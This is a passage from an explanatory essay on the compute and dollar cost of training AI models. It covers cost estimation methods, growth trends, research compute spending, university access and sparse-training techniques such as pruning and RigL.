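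XLNet was trained on TPU v3 chips, which Google does not sell, so Cottier and colleagues estimated what each chip cost the company. Manufacturing alone might have cost about $2,600, and a GPU of similar performance would have sold for about $10,700. They took the geometric mean, about $5,300. The server and network bring the total to $10,600 per chip, which falls to $7,900 after about eleven months of depreciation. The 2.5-day run used 30,720 chip-hours, or 3.5 chip-years, so the hardware lost 7,900 × 3.5 × 0.32, or roughly $9,000, in value. Adding energy and adjusting for inflation brings this close to Epoch AI's figure of $10,000. The 5.5-day run would cost about twice as much.

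An hour on one chip therefore cost Google about 30 cents and a customer $2. The customer's price had to cover the provider's buildings, staff, idle machines and profit, and the $2 was a list price with no discount. The gap is unusually wide because Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay another company's margin on them. Across all the models they studied, Cottier and colleagues found that rental estimates were only about twice the owner's cost. The gap is even wider for T5-11B, another Google model from 2019, than for XLNet. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020) puts one run at well above $1.3 million at list price, while Epoch AI estimates an owner's cost at $80,000.

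A university group that wanted to repeat the XLNet run would have paid close to the rental price. The owner's cost better reflects what Google gave up, but only a company that has already bought the hardware can train at that cost. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate that the chips, servers and network cost $800 million to acquire, twenty times the $40 million they attribute to the run itself.

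The third method covers the whole development of a model. It multiplies the compute of the final run by a factor of 1.2 to 4 to account for experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning, then adds the pay of the researchers and engineers. The pay estimate is based on the number of contributors named on each model's paper, the share of their time they probably spent on the model, and a median compensation of $330,000 a year including equity. Because this method took so much work, the estimates cover only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B.

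### Where the money goes

On average, accelerators make up 44% of the owner's cost for the final run alone, the rest of the server 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%. Energy is therefore a small part of the price, though finding enough electricity in one place can be hard.

Staff pay, including equity, made up 29 to 49% of the full cost of developing the four models, hardware 47 to 64% and energy 2 to 6%. Without equity, the staff share was 19 to 33%. The 49% is for Gemini Ultra, and Cottier and colleagues suspect it is too high, because Google's paper lists 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little on the model. Hardware for the whole development of GPT-4 cost about $90 million, more than twice the cost of the final run.

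These estimates still leave out the data-centre building, the people who run it, the purchase of training data and the interest on money borrowed to buy chips. The building and its equipment are a significant expense. In Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers account for only 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt data centre, which costs $38 billion to build and equip.

Cottier and colleagues could check their estimates against real spending for only two models. The BLOOM project had a grant of about €3 million, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests a true cost of about $1.2 million. Their owner's estimate was $0.8 million and their rental estimate $2 million. For OPT-175B, Meta's logbook records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million, against an owner's estimate of $0.7 million and a rental estimate of $1.5 million. The owner's estimate, their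 preferred method, was too low both times but within their stated margin of error, which is three- to fourfold for models trained on GPUs and fivefold for those trained on TPUs.

### How fast the price has risen

As with compute, errors of that size affect the growth rate less than the estimate for any single model. Cottier and colleagues fitted a trend to 41 models that were among the ten largest by compute at release, and found that the owner's cost of the final run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). Using rental prices instead, they found 2.5-fold growth. When they left out models trained on TPUs, whose costs are the least certain, the estimate rose to about threefold.

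In January 2023, Epoch AI estimated much slower growth, with the cost of large-scale systems rising about 1.6-fold a year between 2015 and 2022. Extending that trend put the cost of a large run at only $80 million at the start of 2030. Grok 4 cost six times that in 2025. The slow growth came largely from the two AlphaGo programs that had also flattened the compute trend. The same work included a forecast that its author adjusted by judgement, which put the most expensive run of 2025 at $380 million, with a 90% interval from $55 million to $1.5 billion. This was much closer to Grok 4's actual cost.

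By November 2026 Epoch AI put growth in training cost at 3.5-fold a year, compared with Cottier and colleagues' estimate of 2.4-fold. Much of the difference probably comes from the models and years covered. Epoch gives its figure alongside its trend for frontier language models since 2020, whereas Cottier and colleagues counted models of every kind from 2016.

Individual estimates from Epoch AI fall in between:

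| Model | Published | Chips | Training compute (FLOP) | Owner's cost (2023 dollars) | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | June 2019 | Google | 6.2 × 10²¹ | $10,000 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Nvidia | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Nvidia | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | Google | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
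| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Nvidia | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |

The cost of a training run rose 250-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4 in a little over five years, or about 2.9-fold a year. Gemini Ultra used more than twice the compute of GPT-4, but its estimated cost is lower because the estimate values Google's chips at roughly what Google pays for them. A cost comparison between a Google model and one trained on Nvidia chips therefore reflects who made the chips as much as the size of the run.

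Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive run would cost a billion dollars by the start of 2027. If the price kept rising 3.5-fold a year since Grok 4, it would have passed a billion dollars in early 2026 and reach about $3 billion by the end of that year. No published estimate for a particular model confirms this. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. The highest estimate in Epoch AI's list for a model published in 2024 is $50 million, for Llama 3.1, but the list includes no models from Anthropic and none from OpenAI after GPT-4. If Amodei was right, the public estimates leave out the most expensive runs.

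### Why cost grows more slowly than compute

A dollar buys more arithmetic every year. If utilisation stays the same,

**growth in cost = growth in compute ÷ growth in chip performance per dollar**

Training compute has grown fivefold a year. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, so cost should grow by 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4-fold a year. This is close to the 3.5-fold growth shown on Epoch AI's dashboard. The 90% interval for the performance gain is 36% to 66%, which would mean that cost grows between 3.0- and 3.7-fold a year.

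A longer record gives nearly the same result. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* reports that 16-bit speed doubles every 1.43 years and release prices double about every five years. Each year, chips therefore become 1.62 times as fast and 1.15 times as expensive, so performance per dollar rises 1.41-fold and training cost should grow about 3.5-fold. The table's estimates for GPT-3 and Grok 4 show a similar trend, with FLOP per dollar rising about 1.44-fold a year between them.

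The gains behind these averages were uneven. Performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when most buyers were still paying for H100s. It then roughly doubled in a year as they switched to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. The H100's price fell only slightly, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Most of the improvement comes from new chips that cost more but are faster by a larger factor. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, adjusted for inflation, and delivers about 200 times the performance.

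Epoch AI measures performance here in bit-operations, multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long therefore shows no gain. The 49% figure excludes the extra FLOP per dollar that a developer can get by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit training, although each FLOP is less precise.

The measure also uses purchase prices, which depend on the buyer. At the end of 2025, a GB300 offered 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and Google's TPU v6e 5.9 times. But Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and an outside customer would not get that price.

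### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known low price for training a large model is DeepSeek's own figure of $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3. The company reported 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining the model took 2.664 million of those hours, training it to handle longer texts took 119,000, and the final training on instructions and preferences took about 5,000.

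The arithmetic is sound, and the 35% utilisation shows that the number of hours is plausible for a model of this size. DeepSeek also paid an ordinary price for its compute, getting about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a little more than the estimate for GPT-4 and less than the one for Grok 4. The run cost little because it needed only 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-4's compute. It needed so little compute partly because the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

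DeepSeek itself wrote that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also leaves out:

- the pay of the researchers and engineers;
- the purchase of the cluster, whose 2,048 chips would have cost about $60 million at the H100's 2023 price, before servers and networking;
- the collection and preparation of the training data;
- the training of a separate reasoning model, whose answers DeepSeek used in the last stage.

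If the range that Cottier and colleagues use for experiments and failed runs applies to DeepSeek, the computing for the whole project would have cost between $7 million and $22 million at the same hourly price. It is fair to compare the $5.6 million with the rental price of another model's final run, but not with a laboratory's annual budget or the price of a data centre.

### Repricing Grok 4 in late 2026

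An estimate based on rental prices also depends on when it is made. Epoch AI priced Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours at $1.90 to $2.20 each, for a total of $490 million. Its estimate from the cost of owning the hardware, including 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, came to the same amount. By late 2026 the H100 was four years old and would be worth little more than a quarter of its original price under the method of Cottier and colleagues, but its rental price had gone up.

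The Korean news site iNews24 reported in September that an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn, up from $2.69 a month earlier (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). The article attributes the rise to a shortage of newer chips, which sent companies back to old ones. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median price advertised by 34 providers was $3.53 (EconoTimes, 2026, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*).

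Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours would cost $674 million at $2.74 an hour and $868 million at the advertised median. The same run on the same chips had become 38 to 77% more expensive in little more than a year. These figures are rough, because a developer that wanted so many hours would negotiate its own contract, and an order of that size could change the market price.

Newer chips would have made the run only slightly cheaper, if at all. The B200, a Blackwell GPU, has about 2.3 times the H100's peak speed at 16-bit arithmetic, so at equal utilisation the run would need about 108 million B200-hours. At September's price of $6.75 an hour, from the same iNews24 article, that is $730 million, compared with $807 million for H100s at the time. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 on 28 November, which raises the total to just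 over $1 billion. The two B200 prices may not come from the same index, and H100 rents were also rising in late November. With 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, the run would need fewer hours on a Blackwell chip, if the model still trained well at that precision.

Rising rents also complicate the owner's cost. The depreciation formula assumes that a chip loses value as better ones appear, but a shortage in 2026 held that value up. An old chip therefore lost less value during a training run, which lowered the owner's cost on paper. But the owner could have rented the chip out for $2.74 or more an hour, and a company deciding whether to start a large run has to count that lost income as part of the price.

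## Judging who can afford to search for better models

To find a better design, a developer has to train many candidates and discard most of them. Sun and colleagues claim that only affluent institutions could afford this. Checking that claim requires knowing how much a whole search costs and who has paid for one.

### A search budget

Researchers cannot tell which of their ideas will work without testing them. A change that helps a small network may do nothing for a large one, and two changes that each help may cancel out when combined. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, treats progress in AI software as the product of two inputs, the labour of devising and coding ideas and the compute used to test them. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour⁰·⁵⁵ × compute⁰·⁴⁵, with exponents from a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.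 By that formula, a laboratory with the same staff as its rival but a twentieth of the research compute would progress about a quarter as fast (20⁻⁰·⁴⁵ ≈ 0.26). Other exponents would give a different result.

The compute bill for the trials is

**cost of trials = price of the final run × (n₁ × f₁ + n₂ × f₂ + …)**

where n is the number of trials of a given size and f is the compute of each as a fraction of the final run. A trial with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens has an f of 1%. Suppose a team plans a final run that costs $5 million:

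| Stage | Runs | Compute of each, relative to the final run | Cost of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening ideas | 300 | 0.1% | $1.5 million |
| Testing the survivors | 30 | 1% | $1.5 million |
| Testing combinations | 10 | 10% | $5 million |
| Full-size attempt, abandoned halfway | 1 | 50% | $2.5 million |
| Final run | 1 | 100% | $5 million |
| Total | 342 | – | $15.5 million |

The final run accounts for a third of the total cost. The ten trials at a tenth of full size cost more than the 330 smaller ones, so the budget depends more on how large a network the team needs to judge its ideas than on how many ideas it has. Running all 340 completed trials at full size would cost $1.7 billion.

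Few groups keep records of their failed trials. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) published theirs for a language-analysis model they developed at a university. A single training run took 120 GPU-hours and would have cost $52 to $175 on rented chips. The whole project took 4,789 runs over 172 days. It used about 240,000 GPU-hours, 2,000 times as many as a single training run, and would have cost $103,000 to $350,000.

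### The search that cost as much carbon as five cars

A much better-known estimate in the same paper concerned architecture search, in which a program proposes network designs, trains each one briefly and builds on the best. Google researchers had used this method to find the Evolved Transformer, a design for language networks. Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes, including fuel. It would have cost $0.9 million to $3.2 million on rented GPUs.

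The estimate starts from the 979 million training steps that Google reported for the search. A large standard network of the time took 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on a machine with eight P100 GPUs. At that speed, the search would have taken about 274,000 hours on such a machine (979 million ÷ 300,000 × 84).

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the search's actual emissions at 3.2 tonnes, which made the estimate by Strubell and colleagues 88 times too high. Two of the paper's researchers had helped run the search. Most of the error, a factor of 18.7, arose because the search tested its designs on a small stand-in network, while the estimate assumed a full-size network at every step. The remaining factor of nearly five came from assuming older GPUs in an average American data centre, when Google had used its own TPUs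 in a more efficient building with cleaner electricity.

The dollar estimate was less wrong than the carbon estimate because Strubell and colleagues had also given a figure for TPUs of about 32,600 hours, at a cost of $44,000 to $147,000. Patterson and colleagues reported 200 TPU chips running for 6.8 days, or 32,640 chip-hours, so the TPU estimate was about right. But there was no public data on TPU power use, so Strubell and colleagues calculated emissions from the GPU estimate, and people remembered that result. Many later writers also quoted the five-car figure as the emissions from training one model.

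Patterson and colleagues also calculated that using the design for a single large chatbot saved about fifteen times as much energy as the search had consumed.

The search cost $44,000 to $147,000, about as much as the XLNet run that Sun and colleagues treated as a sign of unaffordable research. A well-funded university group could have paid for it. But that estimate covers only one successful search, not whatever Google's researchers had tried before it.

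### How far small trials can replace large ones

The Evolved Transformer search needed little compute because small networks were good enough to rank the designs. Scaling laws extend this idea by letting a team train each candidate at several small sizes, fit a curve of loss against compute, and compare the curves at the size it can afford to train once. The design with the lowest loss at one small size may have a curve that flattens sooner, and the team can see this from the fit before paying for a large run.

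Researchers also have to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. The best learning rate normally changes with the size of the network and the number of training tokens. In *Let's Scale Step by Step*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used small trials to predict it for a mixture-of-experts model at the Korean company Kakao. The model has 155 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and Kakao trained it on 10 trillion tokens.

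They first dealt with network size, using maximal update parameterisation, a set of rules that adjusts each layer's starting weights and learning rate to the network's width. With these rules, the same learning rate was best for networks from 0.6 billion to 30.7 billion total parameters, whereas without them the best rate changed as the networks grew.

To find how the best learning rate changes with the number of tokens, they trained a network one quarter the width of the final one five times at different learning rates, using about 500 billion tokens each time. Every 10 billion tokens, they fitted a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of the learning rate and took its lowest point as the best rate. The best rate fell steadily as training went on, and extending the trend as a straight line on logarithmic scales gave 0.000385 for 10 trillion tokens.

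The five trials took 6.5 × 10²² FLOP in total. Kim and colleagues put the final run at 98 times that total, but its active parameters and tokens imply only about 10²⁴ FLOP, or 16 times. The factor of 98 fits better as a comparison with a single trial, which would make the final run about 20 times the total. By either estimate, finding the learning rate took about 5 or 6% as much compute as the final run. A conventional search would have repeated the trials on two wider networks, adding nearly four times the compute of the original five.

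The final run went smoothly, and the model did well for its compute against similar open models. But nobody trained it at other learning rates, so the predicted value may not have been the best one. The prediction also extrapolated to twenty times as many tokens as the longest trial. And a learning rate is easier to transfer than a new kind of layer or a new mixture of data, for which there may be no such rules. Mixtures of experts can reduce the compute needed for each trial but require more trials, because developers also have to decide how to route tokens and how to spread the work among the experts.

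### What companies spend on research compute

Company accounts show what developers spend in practice. Epoch AI has gathered figures for three of them, and its estimate for OpenAI covers a fourth:

| Company | Period | Research compute | Compute for serving models | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $4.5 billion |
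| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $53 million |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $27 million |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from press reports of internal documents and rely partly on projections. At an annual rate, Anthropic spent about 22 times as much on research compute as MiniMax and 11 times as much as Z.ai.

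The $5 billion estimate for OpenAI also involves a guess. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it estimated that OpenAI incurred $2 billion in research costs in 2024. Assuming three years would raise the total to $6 billion.

Epoch AI then estimated that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models cost roughly $500 million, a tenth of the company's spending on research compute. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of that. Its estimate assumes 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each, and the middle of each range gives about $390 million. Even at the top of every range, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of research compute spending.

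Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same comparison for the Chinese companies. Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu also put MiniMax's research compute spending at $141 million for the four quarters to September 2025, slightly less than Epoch AI's figure for the last three of those quarters. The two figures cannot both be right if they measure the same thing, but the discrepancy is too small to change the conclusion.

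These shares imply that research compute costs 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs. Cottier and colleagues had allowed for a factor of only 1.2 to 4. The new ratios are higher partly because they cover everything a company investigates, including models it never releases and basic research that may help later models. The new ratios also compare dollars rather than FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending.

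Spending on compute has grown quickly. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected research compute for 2025 at about $9 billion. In November 2026, Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year. In May, Epoch AI reported testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

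These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they do not show how fast research spending grew. If research has kept a steady share of spending, the cost of searching for better models at the frontier has risen about as fast as the cost of a final training run. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has proposed that laboratories publish how they allocate compute. Regular figures from several companies would show whether research has kept a steady share.

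### Universities and the compute divide

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences for signs that rising compute had pushed universities out of research. After deep learning took off in 2012, large technology companies and the fifty top-ranked universities increased their presence at AI conferences, while universities ranked between 201st and 500th became less represented. Companies published more papers on their own, and when they worked with universities, they mostly chose elite ones.

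Ahmed and Wahed estimated how participation would have developed without deep learning, and used this to argue that deep learning had caused the change. They then used the text of the papers to argue that the divide came from unequal access to compute. This last step is the weakest, because companies were also hiring professors and collecting data that universities lacked. A count of conference papers is also weak evidence of whether a university could still find a better model.

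*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that purely academic teams had become rarer in research that needs the most compute, especially on large general-purpose models. Academics had instead begun studying and adapting models that companies had already trained. Besiroglu and colleagues worried less about losing inventions than about having fewer independent researchers able to examine how influential models were developed. Their data show that academics' retreat coincided with rising compute use, but not that compute caused it.

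For *$100K or 100 Days*, a study of what academics could still train, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions. Most could use between one and eight GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The team then measured how quickly such hardware could train known models. The developers of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, had used 64 GPUs for three days. Khandelwal and colleagues found that, with better settings, 4 GPUs could train the same model in 18 days, using 1,728 GPU-hours instead of 4,608. Even at $2.74 per GPU-hour, the price of renting an H100 in October 2026, the training would cost less than $5,000.

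Many university groups can pay for one training run like Pythia-1B's, and some can pay for dozens. That run used 300 billion tokens and so took about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, while Grok 4 took about 280,000 times as much. Academic groups searching at this scale can find improvements for small networks but cannot check whether those improvements hold for the largest ones.

Public computing programmes give universities access to much larger machines. The US government began piloting its National AI Research Resource in 2024, which offers researchers time on public supercomputers and on equipment from companies. Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips from the same generation as the H100. In 100 days at 30% utilisation, the whole machine could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two-thirds of GPT-4's training compute and 3% of Grok 4's. Many groups share the machine,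 so a single project seldom gets all of it.

Switzerland has gone furthest in devoting a public supercomputer to one model. In 2025 two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a dense language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V3. At 30% utilisation and the October 2026 H100 rent, the run would cost about $16 million. Apertus nevertheless scored well below DeepSeek-V3 on tests of general knowledge. Its developers used only openly available data and respected website owners' opt-out requests, so the two projects differed in more than their budgets. Still, the comparison suggests that a team can have a public supercomputer for the final run and lack the years of experiments that make such a run good. If the ratios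 at OpenAI and the Chinese companies applied to Apertus, the research compute would cost $70 million to $170 million.

### Starting from someone else's model

A group can avoid much of this cost by starting with an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the parameters for others to download and modify. The group then pays only for further training and its own experiments. Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the lag at six to seven months for computer security skills, as of October 2026. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI concluded that frontier capabilities would probably be widely available in less than a year.

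Companies that follow the leaders can save in other ways. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the money goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what worked could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. Followers can read papers, study a rival's model or train on its answers (distillation). Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. If imitation lets followers run fewer experiments, they should use a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax appears to fit this pattern and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to establish whether it holds.

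Starting from a published model limits the kind of research that Sun and colleagues wanted, because its developer has already chosen how many experts it has and how many of them handle each token. Researchers can change these features to some extent, but to compare designs fairly they usually need to pretrain new networks, which requires a search budget of their own.

### Whether the leaders can keep paying

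Sun and colleagues also expected economics to limit wealthy developers. The evidence so far shows lenders and customers paying for very rapid growth. Anthropic announced a plan in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for the plan, much of it before the company's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

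The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for Google TPUs. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the debt. Broadcom, a supplier of the TPUs, promises to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors charged 5.75% interest on the largest portion of that $30 billion, which also has first claim on repayment, and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom doesn't back. A further $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites, where Google has promised to cover some of the losses if the tenant defaults on its rent.

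Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The case supports that conclusion for one unusually fast-growing company, and most of the lenders relied on the credit of much richer suppliers.

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has since fallen as a share of its revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, so compute and infrastructure took 55% of it. A year earlier, those costs were twice the company's revenue. The share rose slightly to 58% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026).

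The commitments have grown even faster. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, and the company had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It can keep the promise only if revenue continues to grow quickly. The firms that build data centres are also stretched. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

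### How far the premise of 2020 holds

For frontier models, the premise is truer now than when Sun and colleagues wrote it. Searching for better ones costs billions of dollars a year, and no university or public programme spends close to that. Cheap credit does not help universities, because investors lend against expected revenue, which universities do not have.

Below the frontier, a developer doesn't need the resources of a technology giant to search for better models. MiniMax was spending a large but smaller sum, at a rate of about $190 million a year. Many university groups can search among networks of a billion parameters, and the corrected price of the Evolved Transformer search shows that such work can produce designs that larger developers use.

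The part about high rewards fits Z.ai and MiniMax well. Z.ai spent nearly seven times its revenue on research compute in the first half of 2025, and MiniMax spent almost three times its revenue over nine months. Only investors who expected much larger sales would have paid for that.

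## Removing weights: pruning and sparse training

The remedy that Sun and colleagues proposed relies on the common finding that developers can often set many of a trained network's weights to zero with little loss of accuracy. Removing weights reduces the compute used in training only if the zeros appear early enough in the run and the chip can skip them.

### Pruning a trained network

Developers usually make a sparse network by pruning. They train a dense network, set the least important weights to zero, and retrain the rest to recover the lost accuracy. The simplest measure of importance is size, since a weight close to zero has little effect on the output. Developers often repeat the last two steps, removing a few more weights each time. Sun and colleagues report that pruning can remove 90 to 97% of the weights from bulky older networks such as AlexNet, but only 50 to 70% from compact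 ones designed for phones.

*Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment* (Agarwalla, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team from the chip maker Cerebras and the software company Neural Magic pruned Llama-2 7B, a Meta language model with 7 billion parameters. Removing half the weights cut the model's average test score from 42.1 to 32.5 at best. Training the remaining weights on 45 billion tokens brought the score back to 40.5. The team then increased the share of weights removed to 70%, trained on another 100 billion tokens and reached 38.7.

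Meta had trained the dense model on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. Even on a chip that skips every zero, the two rounds of retraining add about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 2.6%. The 70% sparse model therefore takes less compute to run than the original but more to train.

For this reason Sun and colleagues ruled out pruning for the largest networks.

Removing weights during the run helps somewhat. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, kept each network dense for the first quarter of training, removed weights over the next half, and trained the sparse network for the last quarter. If S is the final share of zeros, their cost formula simplifies to

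**training FLOP ÷ FLOP of the dense run = 1 − 0.625 × S**

on a chip that skips every zero. A network that ends with 80% zeros takes half the FLOP of the dense run. Even with nearly 100% zeros, it would take 37.5%, and the first quarter of the run still needs enough hardware to train the full dense network.

Frantar and colleagues also compared this gradual method with pruning an image network that was already trained. To reach the same loss with 50 or 75% of the weights set to zero, the gradual method needed four to five times as much data as the pruning stage alone, but at most a quarter as much as dense training and pruning combined. Pruning a trained network therefore uses less data only when that network already exists.

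### Where weights limit accuracy, and where structure does

Sun and colleagues expected sparsity to help most in what they call the "weight dominated" region, where extra weights still improve accuracy. In the "structure dominated" region, the arrangement of the layers limits accuracy instead.

Most pruning research had dealt with structure-dominated networks, which have weights to spare. For a hard problem, they argued, a large design has weights to spare only at sizes that are too expensive to compute. But a version with fewer weights may be affordable and already more accurate than the best version of a smaller design. They illustrated this with hypothetical curves.

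Sun and colleagues ran their one experiment on a narrow version of MobileNetV2, an image network small enough for phones. Each main block expands its input to six times as many channels, which are parallel sets of features, and then shrinks it again. They kept the expanded part fixed and varied the width of the narrow part from half to six times the original, which gave eight dense networks. They then made sparse versions of the largest one by setting weights at irregular positions to zero, matching the smaller networks in weights and FLOP. After training on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the sparse networks were more accurate than the dense ones, and their lead was larger when there were fewer weights. Sun and colleagues suggested that a narrow dense network loses channels, while a sparse one keeps them all and can connect each unit to a different selection of them.

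The result supports the idea that a given number of weights can perform better when spread over a wider network. It is weak evidence about how much compute large models need for training, because the comparison matched the finished networks in size and left out the compute used to produce them. The largest dense network was also easy to train, so the experiment did not test whether a developer can produce a good sparse network without training a dense one.

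Frantar and colleagues explain that comparisons on image networks also favour sparse models. A dense network trained for longer on ImageNet soon starts to memorise its examples, so it does not benefit from extra training that helps a sparse one. Image networks also need careful redesign to shrink well, so a simple scaled-down version is a weak baseline. Language models keep improving with more text, and their smaller versions work well without redesign. Frantar and colleagues therefore wanted sparse models to be compared with dense ones that have as many non-zero weights and use as much training compute. In 2023, they wrote that it was unclear whether sparse models could outperform dense ones under these conditions.

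*Sparse-IFT* (2023) tested the 2020 hypothesis more directly by widening a network and setting just enough of its weights to zero to keep its training FLOP the same. ResNet-18, another image network, scored 70.9% on ImageNet when dense and 74.4% when widened with 90% zeros. A small language model of the GPT-3 design gained much less, with its average score over five tests rising from 33.8 to 34.7 at 75% zeros. These networks were sparse from the first training step, which requires a different method from pruning.

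### Training a network that is sparse from the start

In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis. They suggested that the sparse network left by repeated pruning, which they called a "winning ticket", could have reached the same accuracy as the full network if it had been trained alone from its original random weights.

The lottery ticket hypothesis implies that the dense network is unnecessary, but the only known way to find a winning ticket was to train and prune a dense network first. *Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2019) adds that in larger networks, the weights have to start from values they reached after thousands of training steps. The paper describes it as unclear whether a winning ticket could be found without that earlier training.

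Sparse evolutionary training, introduced in 2018, keeps the network sparse throughout training. It starts with connections at random positions. At intervals during training, it removes the connections with the smallest weights and adds the same number of new ones at random.

Evci and colleagues' own method, RigL, chooses the new connections by their gradients. The gradient of a missing connection shows how quickly the error would change if its weight moved away from zero. At each update, the number of connections that RigL replaces in a layer is

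**k = 0.15 × (1 + cos(π × t ÷ T)) × number of active connections**

where t is the current training step and T the step at which the updates stop. A layer with a million possible connections and 90% zeros has 100,000 active ones. RigL replaces about 30,000 of them in an early update, 15,000 halfway to T, and almost none near the end.

Take a tiny layer with eight possible connections, four of them active. Early in training the formula gives k = 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, which rounds to one replacement:

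| Connection | Weight before | Gradient | Update | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.1 | Keep | 0.80 |
| B | −0.05 | 0.2 | Drop | – |
| C | 0.40 | −0.3 | Keep | 0.40 |
| D | −0.30 | 0.1 | Keep | −0.30 |
| E | – | 0.2 | Leave out | – |
| F | – | −0.9 | Add | 0.00 |
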